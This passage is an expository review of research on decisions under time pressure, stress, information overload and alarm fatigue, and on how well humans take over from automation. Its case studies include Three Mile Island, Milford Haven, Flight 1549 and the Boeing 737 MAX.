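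Studies disagree about the effect of losses, though. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports that hurried participants took more risks to avoid losses and fewer to secure gains, the reverse of what Wegier and Spaniol found. An average across studies is little help in predicting what one person will do in a given emergency.

Part of the confusion may come from mistakes that look like preferences. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had eight students choose between pairs of snacks they had already rated. When they hurried, they picked the snack they had rated higher 75.7% of the time, down from 83.2%, though their tastes had presumably not changed. In the best-fitting model, the students lowered their threshold, and their drift rate varied more from one choice to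 the next.

With gambles, the same kind of inconsistency can look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious person takes the risky option 20% of the time. If time pressure makes them guess on half of their choices, the share rises to (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 35%, and they appear bolder. The same guessing would make a person who normally takes the risky option 80% of the time appear more cautious. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), most tasks for measuring risk taking tend to misclassify random choices as risk seeking. To avoid this kind of confusion, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, treat changes in preference, consistency and strategy as separate possibilities.

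### The people who miss the deadline

Dropping participants who don't answer in time can also bias the results, because they may differ from those who do. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, tested this with 379 people at a laboratory in Munich, who each chose between pairs of lotteries with and without a tight time limit. The limit applied to a set of 12 choices, so participants had to budget their time, and they knew that a missed choice could leave them with the largest possible loss.

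The 90 people who still ran out of time had made better choices than the others when there was no tight limit, but had taken about 50% longer. They were also less likely to choose a lottery that offered a large possible gain but was worse on average, doing so 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others. When time was short, they began just as carefully, spent too long on the early choices and did not reach the last ones.

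If the researchers had dropped these 90 people only from the results with the tight limit, the share of choices that went for the tempting gain would have seemed to rise from 57.4% for the full group without the limit to 60.8% for the remaining 289 people with it. But those 289 people had already chosen the tempting gain 60.7% of the time without the limit. Nearly all of the apparent effect would have come from leaving out the 90 careful people.

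Kocher and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of risk taking and judged that six might have this problem. Most of the others avoided it by setting time limits that hardly anyone missed or that carried no real penalty, so they may not have put people under much pressure. Only one study was clearly free of both faults. A meta-analysis cannot average out a bias that many of its studies share, so Belli and colleagues' results are less reliable than you would expect from the number of participants.

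The findings also matter for hiring. Kocher and colleagues found that intelligence tests and personality questionnaires only weakly predicted how well people did under time pressure. An employer who selects the people who decide best when given plenty of time may well hire someone who runs out of time on the job.

### Time pressure is not the same as stress

Acute stress is the body's short-term reaction to a situation that demands more than a person can readily cope with. The heart speeds up within seconds, and levels of the hormone cortisol rise within minutes and stay high for most of an hour. Time pressure does not always cause stress, for example in a board game, and people can be terrified even when they have plenty of time to think.

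Time pressure and stress often occur together because deadlines are stressful. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants reported 42% less stress when time pressure was low than when it was high. Some experiments make the two impossible to separate. The stress task in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* is mental arithmetic with a time limit that adjusts so that people always have less time than they take on average.

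In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski put 42 participants under stress before they began deciding. Each participant came in on two days. On one day, they gave a speech and did difficult arithmetic aloud in front of two observers, and on the other they did an easier version with nobody watching. Both times, they then solved 72 problems. For each problem, they saw eight items, each with a weight and a value, and had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination was worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit.

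Higher cortisol was associated with worse decisions and with running out of time more often. When the researchers looked at rushed and unrushed decisions separately, stress seemed to impair decisions only when people were also short of time. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026) reports that stress lowered accuracy on rushed decisions by five percentage points overall. On problems where a suitable combination existed, accuracy fell from 83% to 57% under stress and time pressure together. The overall drop was much smaller because people had become more inclined to answer "no", which was wrong on those problems but right on the others.

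This is suggestive, but it doesn't properly test the combination, because every problem had the same 40-second limit and the researchers sorted the decisions afterwards by whether people had run short of time. Stressed people ran short more often, so their rushed decisions may have included problems they would have finished comfortably on a calmer day. The researchers acknowledge they had not planned this analysis and are running follow-up studies. A stronger design would assign short and long limits at random on both days.

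Other results depend on the task. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* (2021) reports no effect on choices about risk, patience and trust, but *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* describes an experiment in which officers' shooting accuracy fell from 85% to 80% when someone fired back. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, suggests that findings on threat are mixed partly because the threat in most experiments has nothing to do with the decision. A person who expects an electric shock whatever they choose is merely distracted, whereas an officer under fire is deciding how to respond to the threat itself.

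### The inverted U

The popular idea that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, in an upside-down U, is usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law. It is named after an experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908, which measured learning in mice, not arousal or decisions under pressure. They gave the mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes and counted how many trials the mice needed to learn which was right. The mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks on the harder versions of the task, but on the easiest version they learned faster with stronger shocks. The experiment used only a few mice at each shock strength.

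The curve is also hard to prove wrong. If stress improves performance, the person must have started on the left of the peak, and if stress harms it, on the right. If performance doesn't change, they may have moved from one side to the other. A fair test needs at least three levels of arousal, measured independently of performance, but most stress experiments compare only two conditions.

A single curve also can't describe how stress affects people who get better at one thing and worse at another. Doroc and colleagues note that acute stress tends to weaken working memory and flexible thinking but can strengthen the ability to hold back a response. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that stressed paramedics in a simulated heart emergency carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps as well as ever, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the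 case got worse. Hou and colleagues favour the explanation that stress helps people who believe they can meet the demands and harms those who believe they can't, which would mean that two paramedics with the same raised heart rate could perform very differently.

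## What happens when there is more information than a person can take in?

A paramedic who stays calm can still fall behind if the heart monitor, the radio and the patient's family all demand attention at once. This is information overload, a state in which relevant information arrives faster than a person can process it in the time available. If signals arrive at a rate of λ per second and each takes s seconds to deal with, they take up a share

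ρ = λs

of the person's time. When ρ is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the signals keep coming. An operator who needs 30 seconds per alarm and gets three a minute has a ρ of 1.5, and after ten minutes ten alarms are waiting.

Quantity alone does not cause overload. Someone who has a month to read a 500-page manual is not overloaded. Difficulty is also different from overload, since a single ambiguous reading can baffle an operator who has nothing else to do. Difficulty adds to overload only by raising s. Irrelevant signals also add to overload, because a person has to look at them to find out that they are irrelevant.

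People can fall behind even when ρ is below 1, because signals tend to come in clusters. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and variable handling times, the average wait is sρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the average handling time. If signals take 30 seconds to handle on average, the average wait is 30 seconds at a ρ of 0.5, two minutes at 0.8 and nine and a half minutes at 0.95. An operator with 5% of their time free may therefore respond far too late.

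### The overload curve

The idea grew out of experiments like Hick's, which treated a person as a communication channel. *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload* (Taylor, 1971) reviews these experiments. The channel's estimated capacity was about 6 bits per second in several of them and 12 to 24 in others, depending partly on how easy the signals were to tell apart. Taylor also repeats an estimate by American engineers that people in a large city took in about 300 bits a minute, a fifth of what the engineers assumed was the human limit. Averages like this are a poor guide to overload, because a person can be well below the limit over a year and still be far above it for ten minutes.

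Taylor gives the psychiatrist James G. Miller much of the credit for the overload hypothesis. Miller (1960) suggested that overload produces similar performance curves and defences at every level of behaving systems, and that it might explain some mental illness. His list of defences included skipping signals, letting them queue, answering less precisely and giving up.

The claim that decisions improve and then worsen as information is added usually goes back to a 1965 experiment by Siegfried Streufert and Harold Schroder. Groups played a war game about invading an island and received different amounts of information. Streufert and Schroder counted how many decisions built on one another, and this number rose with the amount of information and then fell. Groups of people who had scored high on a test of abstract thinking connected more decisions than groups who had scored low, but both peaked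 at the same amount of information. The experiment did not measure how good the decisions were, and decisions that build on one another can still add up to a bad plan.

There is still good reason to expect a peak. Suppose that n equally useful pieces of information reduce a person's uncertainty to 1/n, and that handling each piece adds a penalty of 0.02. The total, 1/n + 0.02n, is 0.54 with two pieces, falls to its minimum of 0.28 with seven, and rises to 0.45 with twenty. If the person has more time and the penalty drops to 0.005, the best number rises to 14. The peak therefore depends on the time available, so no single number of items marks the point of overload in every situation. Irrelevant items add the penalty without reducing uncertainty, so even one does harm.

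Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested whether detection depends on how fast alarms arrive or on what share of them matter. Forty-five people sorted messages on a screen into four kinds of target alarm and a fifth category for everything else. The messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. People detected targets less well at one message per second than at the two slower rates, and detection did not differ between those two. The share of targets made no detectable difference.

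This only weakly supports treating overload as a rate problem. The effect of rate barely reached statistical significance, and with just five participants for each combination of rate and share, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of share. Participants also had to classify every message, whereas people at work stop looking at a source that is usually wrong.

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, Uhack (2010) ran a more realistic test with 39 volunteers on a pipeline simulator. Performance dropped sharply when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* adds that response times did not differ at one, two, five and ten alarms. Performance stayed level and then dropped, without the rise that the curve predicts. This makes sense because an alarm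 about a new fault does not help anyone deal with the previous one.

Removing information does not always help. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 study of a display that cut the number of alarms by 80%. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. The display also introduced colour coding, so the reduction in alarms may not have caused these results, but operators sometimes use apparently redundant alarms to follow what a plant is doing.

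### How people miss things

People can cope with too many signals by filtering them, usually by attending to one source and ignoring the rest. In 1953 Colin Cherry played a different message into each ear and asked people to repeat one of them aloud. They could say almost nothing about the other message, and did not notice when it changed from English to German. In 1959 Neville Moray found that listeners did not recognise words that had played 35 times in the ignored ear. Operators also filter alarms. In a 1972 study that Stanton and colleagues mention, when seven alarms came up together, a skilled operator never seemed to use more than four and often used only one.

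Filtering is useful if a person picks the right signals, but people can also fix on one thing and stop noticing others. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) calls this attention tunnelling. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules. The scans included a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. Searching hard for one kind of thing was enough to make them miss it, even though they were not overloaded.

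People can miss loud sounds too. In 2014 Frédéric Dehais and colleagues had 28 pilots land in a flight simulator while an alarm signalled a fault in the landing gear. All of them noticed it in a calm landing. When they also faced windshear, a sudden change in the wind, 11 of the 28 did not report the alarm or react properly to it. Hou and colleagues describe similar lapses in ambulance work, such as not hearing radio calls when busy or not noticing during a procedure that a patient is getting worse. A colleague who did hear the call may assume that everyone else did, and the crew members then act on different information.

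Signals that people notice can also cause errors and delays, because they interrupt other work. In 2014 Erik Altmann and colleagues gave 300 people a task whose steps had to be done in a fixed order, and interrupted them with short typing jobs. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. An operator who gets an alarm every 30 seconds will often still be dealing with the last one. The time spent on each alarm then includes working out where they left off, which increases s and raises ρ further.

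### Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds later. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. A panel light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

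During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. One operator said afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

The operators relied on a single cue, the water level in a tank called the pressuriser. They had been trained never to let the cooling system fill completely, and the level was rising. Less than five minutes into the accident, they turned off one of the two emergency pumps and reduced the flow from the other. But they should have realised from the combination of falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that the reactor was losing water.

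Overload explains the first few minutes better than the next two hours. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, which was long enough for the operators to go through every alarm on the panel. They mainly lacked an explanation that fitted what they saw. A technical superintendent who arrived 45 minutes into the accident had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. An engineer at another utility had analysed this combination more than a year earlier, but the President's Commission found that nobody had passed the warning to the companies running the plants.

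The crew had also learned to discount one warning. An emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, so the crew attributed the new readings to leftover heat.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later part of the plant exploded. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

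*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists several failings besides the number of alarms. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the valve reading, but they would have left the operators more time to question it. The main chance to prevent the explosion came in the hours before the final flood of alarms, when shutting the unit down would still have helped.

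### How many alarms can one person handle?

In 1999 a British industry body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), published a guide that set limits for alarm systems. The limits are an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the guide's fourth edition. Engineers now commonly call more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines the flood as ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

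According to Emerson, which sells control systems, the limits on alarm rates rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a later check, in which researchers analysed videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research on workload suggested that people should not be busy more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

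It is reassuring that the result closely matches an existing limit, but the match may be partly luck, since a different plant or display would give a different time. The 80% rule is still sensible. In the queueing model, when an operator is busy 80% of the time and needs 49 seconds per alarm, the average alarm already waits more than three minutes. At 49 seconds per alarm, two operators would have needed nearly two hours to handle the 275 alarms at Milford Haven.

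Researchers at Louisiana State University tested higher alarm rates with working refinery operators and pipeline controllers. According to Chemical Processing, participants spent 19 seconds on each alarm when 15 arrived in ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did, at which point a queue began to form. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each take about 780 seconds, but ten minutes has only 600. Participants kept up with urgent alarms by spending less time on the others. They had no other duties in the experiment, so 30 alarms in ten minutes is closer to an upper limit than to a safe working rate.

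With ten alarms in ten minutes, the professionals were no faster than the students, but with 20 they were about twice as fast. A manager who compares staff on a quiet day could wrongly conclude that experience makes no difference.

| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA limit, normal operation | Under 1 |
| EEMUA limit, after a major upset | 10 |
| Students respond more slowly | 20 |
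| Professionals with no other duties build up a queue | 30 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |

Many control rooms have exceeded these limits by a wide margin. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* repeats an account that the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. Reising and Montgomery compared 37 operator consoles at refineries and chemical plants. About a third met the limit for normal operation, but only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may not have had an upset. Twenty-four consoles had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably worse.

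### Alarms that nobody answers

Unlike alarm floods, which are occasional, hospital monitor alarms sound all day. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues reported that five intensive care units in California had 187 audible alarms per bed per day over a month of recordings. Of the more than 12,000 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite studies that put the share of invalid alarms in clinical settings between 85% and 99.4%.

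Staff who hear many false alarms respond less readily, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for a study published in 2015. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when a patient's monitor had sounded more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers did not assign alarm rates at random, so part of the delay may reflect correct judgements about particular patients, such as when a nurse has just seen that a child is fine and that the child keeps kicking off a sensor.

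Security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, have the same problem. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which analysts reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, that they could not deal with 67% of them and that 83% were false. These figures are self-reported, and Vectra sells software that promises to reduce this burden. If the figures are right, about 760 alerts a day are real, and analysts who skipped alerts at random would miss about 510 of those. Analysts presumably choose better than that, but an attacker who knows which kinds of alert they skip can try to trigger only those.

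Conklin and colleagues call it rational to dismiss a display as noise when nearly all its alerts have been false, but catastrophic when a real one arrives. Suppose, for example, that one alarm in 1,000 means a patient is in danger. A nurse who assumes that the next alarm is false will be right 99.9% of the time. Even after 500 alarms, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that the nurse has never met a real one, so experience seems to confirm that ignoring them is safe. But a ten-bed unit with 187 alarms per bed per day has 1,870 alarms a day, of which about two are real, so ignoring them all would mean missing about 13 emergencies a week.

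The nurse's belief about each alarm is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring the alarm. At 30 seconds per check, finding one patient in danger takes about eight hours of checking, which most hospitals would consider worthwhile. But checking all 1,870 alarms would take almost 16 hours of nursing time a day, and the nurse who hears one is often busy with another patient who certainly needs care.

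A real alarm may also come when operators are busiest and most likely to dismiss it. Conklin and colleagues discuss submarine crews who have to watch for cyberattacks alongside their other duties. The crew's workload is highest when the boat is near the surface in crowded waters, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage.

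## Can a person who has only been monitoring take over in time?

People can also miss a signal because almost nothing has happened for hours. Someone who supervises reliable automation spends most of a shift this way, then has seconds to act if the machine fails. They start at a disadvantage to a person already doing the task because they don't expect a fault, may not be looking, and may lack recent practice and a clear idea of what is going on.

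### Watching for something rare

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. (This is Raymond Klein, not the Klein who interviewed fire officers.)

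The decline is well established, but *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still lists its cause as an open problem. People might get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking. These are hard to separate because most people in such experiments raise few false alarms. Growing reluctance should reduce both correct reports and false alarms, but false alarms that are already near zero can't fall much further, so the result looks like a loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate think this explains some, but not all, of the apparent losses of ability.

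Rarity makes people miss targets even without a long watch. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target, but could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common.

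A calculation shows why they might do this. Suppose each picture gives an impression of danger, which averages 0 for harmless pictures and 2.5 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If half the pictures are dangerous, a person makes the fewest mistakes by reporting anything above 1.25. Now suppose only 100 pictures in 10,000 are dangerous:

| Cutoff | Dangerous pictures missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
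|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 | 1,046 | 1,057 |
| 3.09 | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The higher cutoff gives the fewest mistakes overall, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the dangers. The lower cutoff is better only if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. In many safety jobs a miss is at least that bad, but people seem to respond to how often they are wrong.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The effect was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Prompt feedback helps people learn valid cues, but it also teaches them that faults are rare. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Few experiments used targets rarer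 than 1%, although serious faults in automated systems are often much rarer.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. The argument has six premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
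2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner, and then be unsure whether the plant or their own control is at fault.
3. Working out what is wrong requires knowledge of the process. People learn this by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often.
4. Good decisions depend on a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get one.
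5. People cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.
6. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

An operator who only monitors is therefore given a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

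Bainbridge also argues that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more information, the person can't check each one as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why a person should decide which results to accept. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator takes over late and in a worse situation.

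Bainbridge states the fifth premise too strongly. Vigilance experiments show that people miss more signals as time passes, not that they become useless after half an hour. An alarm can do some of the watching, although she asks who will notice if it fails. The second and third premises depend on how much people practise, so a company can weaken them with simulators or regular manual work. The fourth is harder to avoid, because even a person who has kept their skills for years still needs to find out what is happening now.

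Bainbridge concludes that the response to failures that develop within seconds and without warning must be automatic. She says nobody should build the system if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Experiments on taking over

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, with varying help from a computer program. In one condition they decided alone. In the others, the program recommended a choice, acted if they agreed, acted unless they objected, or decided everything itself. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

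People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after it failed. They also had poorer situation awareness, because they had perceived the basic facts as well as people working by hand but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working through a problem to passively following the automation's answer. Workload was not an obvious explanation, since participants did not report significantly different workloads.

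In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work, and when it chooses or carries out actions instead of only presenting information. Using rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, they found that higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because bigger trees fall harder.

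The trade-off looked much steeper when machines went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This finding has become influential advice for designers, but only two of the six experiments behind it measured performance after a breakdown. The general trade-off is better supported, though only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery, and five of those nine found that more automation made it worse. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

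*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and performance in failures did not get worse. In a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that a valve in the plant failed, while the automation that guided the crews kept working. They also object that the awareness measure captured which readings mattered, not whether the crews knew their current values. Wickens and Onnasch were defending their own result, but the first objection is strong, because a crew whose automation still works is not taking over from it. The study does show that more automation need not make experts worse at dealing with a fault in the plant.

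More recent experiments support part of the original finding. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students look for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half of the students, an automated system highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and for the other half, it separated conflicting aircraft itself. Both systems missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts but did not resolve significantly fewer of them.

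The study did not replicate an earlier finding that people recovered more slowly after their trust in the automation rose. Across both systems, people resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, and fewer when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual. A supervisor therefore can't safely assume that a trusting operator is inattentive.

Less automation is not always safer. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people did a similar task and the automation failed just once. When the highlighting was their only help and it failed, the share of people who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than when a system that resolved conflicts failed. They had apparently relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. But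 when people had both aids and only the automatic resolution failed, the highlighting helped them spot the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. An aid that directs attention is therefore a valuable backup, but it is dangerous if people stop looking anywhere else.

### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. They measured each time from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The averages ranged widely. The average was 0.87 seconds in an experiment where people braked for a bright red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in one where they had a 60-second countdown.

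Drivers with the countdown were not slow in the sense that matters in an emergency. They had a minute and used some of it. Zhang and colleagues accordingly distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they are motivated to. They also cite a 2017 review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which 87 average takeover times had a mean of 2.96 seconds. The review's figures for the most common time budgets show the effect of urgency:

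| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

These figures come from different experiments, so the time budget may not explain all of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues also found that urgency shortened takeover times when they compared conditions within the same study.

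Drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a device or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. They were faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request, and faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. Most of the experiments used simulators, where a takeover comes within the session, but someone driving a reliable car may go months without one. This lack of recent practice suggests that drivers on the road may be slower than these averages.

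Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the extremes of the distribution. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The average driver would then meet a seven-second deadline with four seconds to spare, but about one driver in 120 would miss it, or more than 8,000 in a million takeovers.

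Drivers can take back the controls quickly and still manoeuvre unsafely, because they may grab the wheel almost by reflex and only then work out where the other cars are. In 2016 Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues found that distracting tasks hardly affected how soon drivers were physically ready to steer, but made their steering worse. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning reacted faster than those given seven, but less well. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automated driving. A driver who has to swerve after five seconds will therefore do so before their steering has settled, though this does not mean the car is out of control for the full 40 seconds.

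UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and matches the time described as adequate in one review cited by Zhang and colleagues, but it is much less than drivers took to steady their steering.

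A hazard can still appear during the ten seconds. If a crash is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself, and after a severe failure the car may begin to stop immediately. This follows Bainbridge's rule for very fast failures. Drivers of partly automated cars, which require constant supervision, have no such protection. They may get no request to take over, so their time budget starts when the danger first becomes visible, whether or not they are looking.

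### Two assumptions about pilots

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain took over the controls from the first officer about 12 seconds after the bird strike. About 20 seconds after the strike, he told the controller that they were turning back, and a minute after it, he said they might end up in the Hudson River. The aircraft came down on the river about three and a half minutes after the strike, and all 155 people survived.

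The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots in a simulator try to reach an airport after the bird strike. When they turned back immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow time to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and the aircraft crashed. The NTSB said the immediate turns did not reflect real conditions because the simulator pilots already knew what had happened and what to do. It concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

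A single delayed attempt can't show exactly when the airport went out of reach, and nearly half of the immediate turns also failed. But the comparison shows how easily people judging in hindsight overlook the time needed to understand the situation. The real crew had been actively flying, so someone who had only been monitoring would probably have needed longer.

The same omission had worse consequences in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, counteract it and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved it.

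According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing expected pilots to react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees each time. At that rate, the tail would move 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

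The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had covered the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real flights, the fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to recognise one problem among several, which the test pilots had not had to do. The captain of the first flight that crashed was flying by hand and countered the movement more than 20 times, so he was not inattentive. But he had not identified the cause, and he did not switch off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had left MCAS, the software that commanded the movement, out of the pilots' manual.

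### When the machine acts first

Some automated systems finish acting before a person can understand what they are doing. In 2013 Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US stock prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds.

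A person waiting for a known signal can press a button in a fifth of a second, so some of these events were slow enough for a person to respond. But a trader would first have to notice which stock was moving and decide whether the price was wrong. Johnson and colleagues attributed the events to trading programs reacting to one another. Anton Golub and colleagues argued in 2012 that most such crashes came from a type of order that can sweep through several price levels at once. Under either explanation, a human trader would be too late to intervene.

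The failure at the trading firm Knight Capital was much slower. On 1 August 2012, the firm's software began sending unintended orders when the market opened. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still contained an old program that did not register when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

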